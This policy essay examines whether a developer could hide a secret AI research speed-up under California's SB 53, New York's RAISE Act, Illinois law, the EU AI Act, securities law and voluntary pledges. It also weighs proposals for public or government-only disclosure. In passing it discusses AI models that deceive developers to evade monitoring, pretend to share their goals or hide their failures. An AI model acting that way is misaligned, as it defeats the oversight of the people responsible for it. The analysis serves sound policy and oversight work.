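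An earlier version of the bill may have required more. In August 2025 it still had a section called "Internal use assessment publication", according to Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025). An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to manage and disclose risks while government bodies check their claims. But SB 53 provides for little checking of claims about internal use. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but not the quarterly summaries, and gives it no express power to inspect companies. The office may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but the law has no similar provision for the summaries.

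A company must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The speed-up alone wouldn't count, and neither would theft of the model's weights unless it led to death or injury. A foreign government could therefore steal the model during the speed-up without the company having to file an incident report. The most relevant kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

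SB 53 does restrict lying. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company would break this rule by saying its internal models posed no serious danger when it knew otherwise. But it might not break the rule by falsely saying that progress had been slow lately, because it could argue that the statement wasn't about catastrophic risk.

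The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. It would do little to deter a company that expected secrecy to bring it a decisive advantage. The fine could still matter to a company that cared about its reputation, because only the attorney general can seek it and would have to do so in court.

Some developers fall outside some or all of these rules. A company with no product and little revenue, as Safe Superintelligence planned to be, wouldn't have to send summaries of internal use, however powerful its model was. It would have to report incidents if it had used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, but the fines apply only to large developers. A breakthrough in algorithms could also let a large company train a stronger model while staying below that threshold. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology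 must recommend each year whether to change these definitions.

### Employees who want to report it

An employee could report a takeoff that the company had not disclosed. SB 53 protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

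California's AI whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trained the model and watched it take over her team's work probably wouldn't qualify. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. Contractors also lost their protection, according to the State Assembly's analysis.

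The engineer could still use California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities. But if the company has sent its summaries on time and told no lies, she may have no violation to report. Neither law gives her a clear right to go to a newspaper, as Mills's sources did.

A large developer must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. It must give an employee who files a report monthly updates on its investigation, and share such reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. An eight-week takeoff might end after the employee had received only one or two updates and before the directors had seen the report.

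### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, so it has the same gaps. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days. They must also send quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which must approve any other schedule.

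Unlike California's law, the RAISE Act expressly allows the office to share these summaries with other government bodies, which would help an official who spotted something alarming and wanted a second opinion. But the Act has no section on whistleblowers, and it applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A company that kept its secret model and everyone who used it in California might not have to report it to New York.

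Illinois's governor signed the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The act requires developers to send similar summaries to the state's emergency management agency and report incidents within 72 hours. Its whistleblower rules closely follow California's.

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must also publish a safety framework and pay for an annual outside audit. The auditor can see all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit and must check whether the company is assessing its internal models as it promised. The company then has 30 days to publish the auditor's report, with redactions. An auditor working there during the takeoff might discover it, but otherwise the report would mostly describe how well the company had behaved before the takeoff.

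### The European Union

The EU AI Act mostly covers models that a company puts on the European market. It exempts research, testing and development before that point. Its introductory text also excludes a developer's own model if the developer uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that a Californian company uses only to do AI research internally probably falls outside the Act.

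EU law could still cover the model if the company planned to sell it in Europe. A provider of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its training has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission would then hear about a large model before it went on sale. The notice would show that the model was large, but not that it had made research five times as fast.

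How the company made the secret model also matters. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat all of a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, which begins with the first large training run. If the company made its secret model by further training one it already sold in Europe, it would struggle to argue that the Act's duties to assess and reduce serious risks didn't apply. It could argue this much more easily if it had trained the secret model from scratch.

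The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, calls for more detail. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their riskiest models, including how they use it to develop other models. They update the report on their most capable model at least every six months, but only if that model is on the market. The Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the Act since August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. That limit is at least 15 times California's maximum for a single violation.

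### Shareholders

Since it went public on 19 November 2026, Anthropic has also had duties to the people who trade its shares. News of a fivefold speed-up would surely affect the share price, but American law doesn't require a listed company to announce everything that might affect it. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence doesn't violate the main rule against securities fraud, though a half-truth can.

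A listed company must report certain events, such as a bankruptcy or a serious cyberattack, within four business days, but a research breakthrough isn't one of them. Its quarterly reports must discuss known trends likely to affect its finances, but a takeoff that began on 2 January and lasted eight weeks would end on 27 February, and the report on that quarter wouldn't be due until May.

The main American stock exchanges also tell companies to release important news promptly. They allow some delay for good reasons, and a company that wanted secrecy would offer one, perhaps national security. The exchange can halt trading in the company's shares or eventually delist them, but only if it learns that the company is hiding something.

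The rule against half-truths may be a greater obstacle, especially for a company that has published figures about its research. If Anthropic kept telling investors that AI had roughly doubled the pace of its research after the real speedup had reached fivefold, shareholders who sold too cheaply could sue over losses that might run to billions of dollars. Executives who knew about the speedup couldn't legally buy shares, and the company would have trouble selling new ones without disclosing it. A company with enough cash could still say nothing for eight weeks.

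The table sets out how each rule applies to the company in the example.

| Rule and status in December 2026 | What triggers a report | Who receives it | How soon | Does the public learn? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, internal use (in force) | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on the company's own schedule | No | $1 million per violation |
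| California, incidents (in force) | Certain deaths, injuries or damage, or a model that deceives its developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Only through anonymous yearly totals | $1 million per violation |
| New York (from January 2027) | The same as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Three months for internal use, 72 hours for incidents | Only through anonymous yearly totals of incidents | $1 million, then $3 million |
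| Illinois (mostly from January 2027) | The same, plus an annual audit from 2028 | Emergency management agency; also the attorney general for incidents | Three months for internal use, 72 hours for incidents | Yearly incident totals and redacted audits | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act (in force for general-purpose models) | Large-scale training of a model meant for the European market | European Commission | Two weeks | It may learn that the model exists | 3% of revenue or €15 million |
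| Securities law (in force) | A regular report, a share sale or a misleading statement | Investors | Usually the next quarterly report | Yes | No fixed limit on damages |

A company could therefore obey all these rules and still keep the speed-up from the public for eight weeks. If it kept careful records and wrote frank summaries, a few officials in California might hear about it.

### Voluntary promises

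In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. METR's eleven-week review of Anthropic was a temporary version of this. In November, Anthropic was still planning the permanent version, and OpenAI had given no public sign that its evaluators had started work.

Evaluators could expose a hidden takeoff only if they saw every internal model and had the right to report what they found to someone outside the company. Even with evaluators on site, a company could keep a takeoff secret if it could show them an old model or hold back their report for three months.

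California may eventually require something similar. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that two laws signed on 9 September regulate who may audit AI but don't require any developer to have an audit. Nine days later, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an order that raised the possibility of placing state-approved verifiers inside frontier companies. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November the state recommended new legislation that would include continuing oversight of developers. Both measures were still proposals in December.

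The accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House on 29 September is also voluntary. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes the federal approach as favouring self-regulation over government oversight. Nobody can sue a company for breaking the accord, and an auditor who reports to the board might not tell the public anything.

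Companies' own safety frameworks come closest to addressing the example directly. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 set a "critical" threshold for AI that improves itself. A model would cross it if it helped produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and kept up that pace for several months. An eight-week takeoff would be over before it met that test. The framework also counted an AI researcher better than any human as critical, which OpenAI might recognise sooner. But crossing the threshold would require OpenAI to stop further development until it had worked out adequate safeguards, and wouldn't require an immediate public announcement. (Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules.)

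SB 53 makes these frameworks partly binding, because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own. But the developer can change its framework, and has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change. It could weaken an inconvenient commitment at the start of a takeoff and not tell the public until a month later.

### Kokotajlo's case for telling everyone

In his essay for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo proposed rules that would make it impossible to train AGI secretly without breaking a public commitment. He first wants chief executives to say that doing so would be unsafe and unethical, and to promise not to. Companies would then commit to four kinds of openness, and governments would write such duties into law:

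- Once its AI reached a set score on certain tests, a company would publish its best internal results on every important measure of ability.
- At least 10,000 outside researchers would get closely monitored access to every model the company was still using internally.
- The company would publish a safety case, a detailed argument for why its AI wasn't endangering the public, and keep it up to date.
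- Employees could criticise the safety case in public without asking the company to approve their posts.

The company in the example would break the first commitment if it left its new model's scores off the list. If the law required publication, the engineer who wanted to report the company could also report the missing scores. Under SB 53, she struggles to find a violation because silence is mostly legal.

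Kokotajlo has two main reasons for wanting so many people to know. One is that a small group would probably make mistakes about safety. Before the first atomic test, some Manhattan Project physicists worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated that it wouldn't. Kokotajlo expects arguments with similar stakes inside a secret AGI project, but with more speculation and fewer calculations. For example, the staff might have to decide whether an AI was only pretending to share their goals, or whether to spend months redesigning it so that they could read its thoughts.

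He is particularly worried about failures that an AI would try to hide. Developers can notice and correct a model's bad arithmetic, but a model that has learned the wrong goals and is more capable than they are may stop them from noticing, so a single failure of this kind could be catastrophic. He thinks openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. That range is a guess, but even going from 30 people to 300 would let several teams look for the same fault independently.

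His other reason is that the same small group would have unprecedented power if the AI did work as intended. They could even use it to take over the government. He admits that they would still make the decisions under openness, but other people would know what they were deciding in time to object.

### Rivals, thieves and saboteurs

An obvious objection to openness is that it would help competitors. Learning of a jump in the company's scores might spur them to race harder, though formal models give conflicting results on whether openness makes a race more dangerous. Kokotajlo's proposals wouldn't reveal how to build the AI, but competitors who got access to it could train their own AI on its answers.

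Access for 10,000 researchers would be hard to police. If only one in 1,000 secretly worked for a foreign government, that government would have ten people using the model. They wouldn't have the weights, and the company could limit how many questions they asked, but they could learn which abilities were worth stealing. A smaller group would be easier to vet but would provide fewer of the independent checks Kokotajlo wants.

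Publishing the scores might also lead to sabotage. Regular scores could reassure a nervous rival state until a takeoff began, but a sudden jump might provoke it to attack, and that is when the public would most need to see the scores.

Kokotajlo accepts that bad actors would find some things out sooner. He thinks company leaders and officials would exaggerate this danger, because he expects China to find out anyway and doesn't think a safety case would help it go faster. His argument is weaker for a small, closely guarded project that Chinese spies might not have penetrated.

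### Telling only the government

A company could avoid some of these dangers by telling only the government. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) recommend something close to this. They expect companies to use some of their most advanced AI only internally, perhaps permanently, and worry that a company could gain enough power this way to disrupt democracy.

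Stix and colleagues want developers to write a system card before using a highly advanced model internally, and to share it with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. One team inside the company would supervise how people used the model, and a separate board would oversee decisions about it. The company would also prepare emergency plans with the government and test for scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

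In the example, officials would learn about the model before it had done any research, instead of up to three months afterwards. They might still underestimate the model if the speed-up surprised the company too, so they would need updates while it was in use. Stix and colleagues draw partly on the rules for dangerous germs, new chemicals and pesticides, under which authorities often assess risks before a product reaches customers. They suggest the government could offer energy and better security in return for the information. This would appeal to a company that feared theft, but less to one that feared nationalisation.

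Stix and colleagues also examined more than 20 existing and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. They found that in most of them one could read "deploy" to include more than public or commercial release, and that a few definitions explicitly covered internal use. California, New York and Illinois later chose a definition that requires a third party, which leaves much less room for that reading.

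Telling only the government works badly if the government also wants to keep the secret. Kokotajlo expects a company to tell the president because the White House could help it discredit whistleblowers. The officials who received the system card would be part of the small group whose power he worries about, and they might ask the company to tell fewer people.

SB 53 would offer limited protection if the White House wanted to hide a takeoff. The law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so the White House might be able to sign a contract that forbade the company to send California its summaries. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal activity.

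A takeoff would be harder to keep secret if several governments were told about it. From January 2027, state offices in California, New York and Illinois could all receive summaries from the same company, and officials in three states are less likely to agree to stay silent than a handful of people in Washington. But each office must restrict who sees the summaries, and none has to warn the public. The summaries would do little to expose a takeoff the White House wanted to keep secret unless at least one office had the right to publish what it learned, or a duty to tell a legislature that could.
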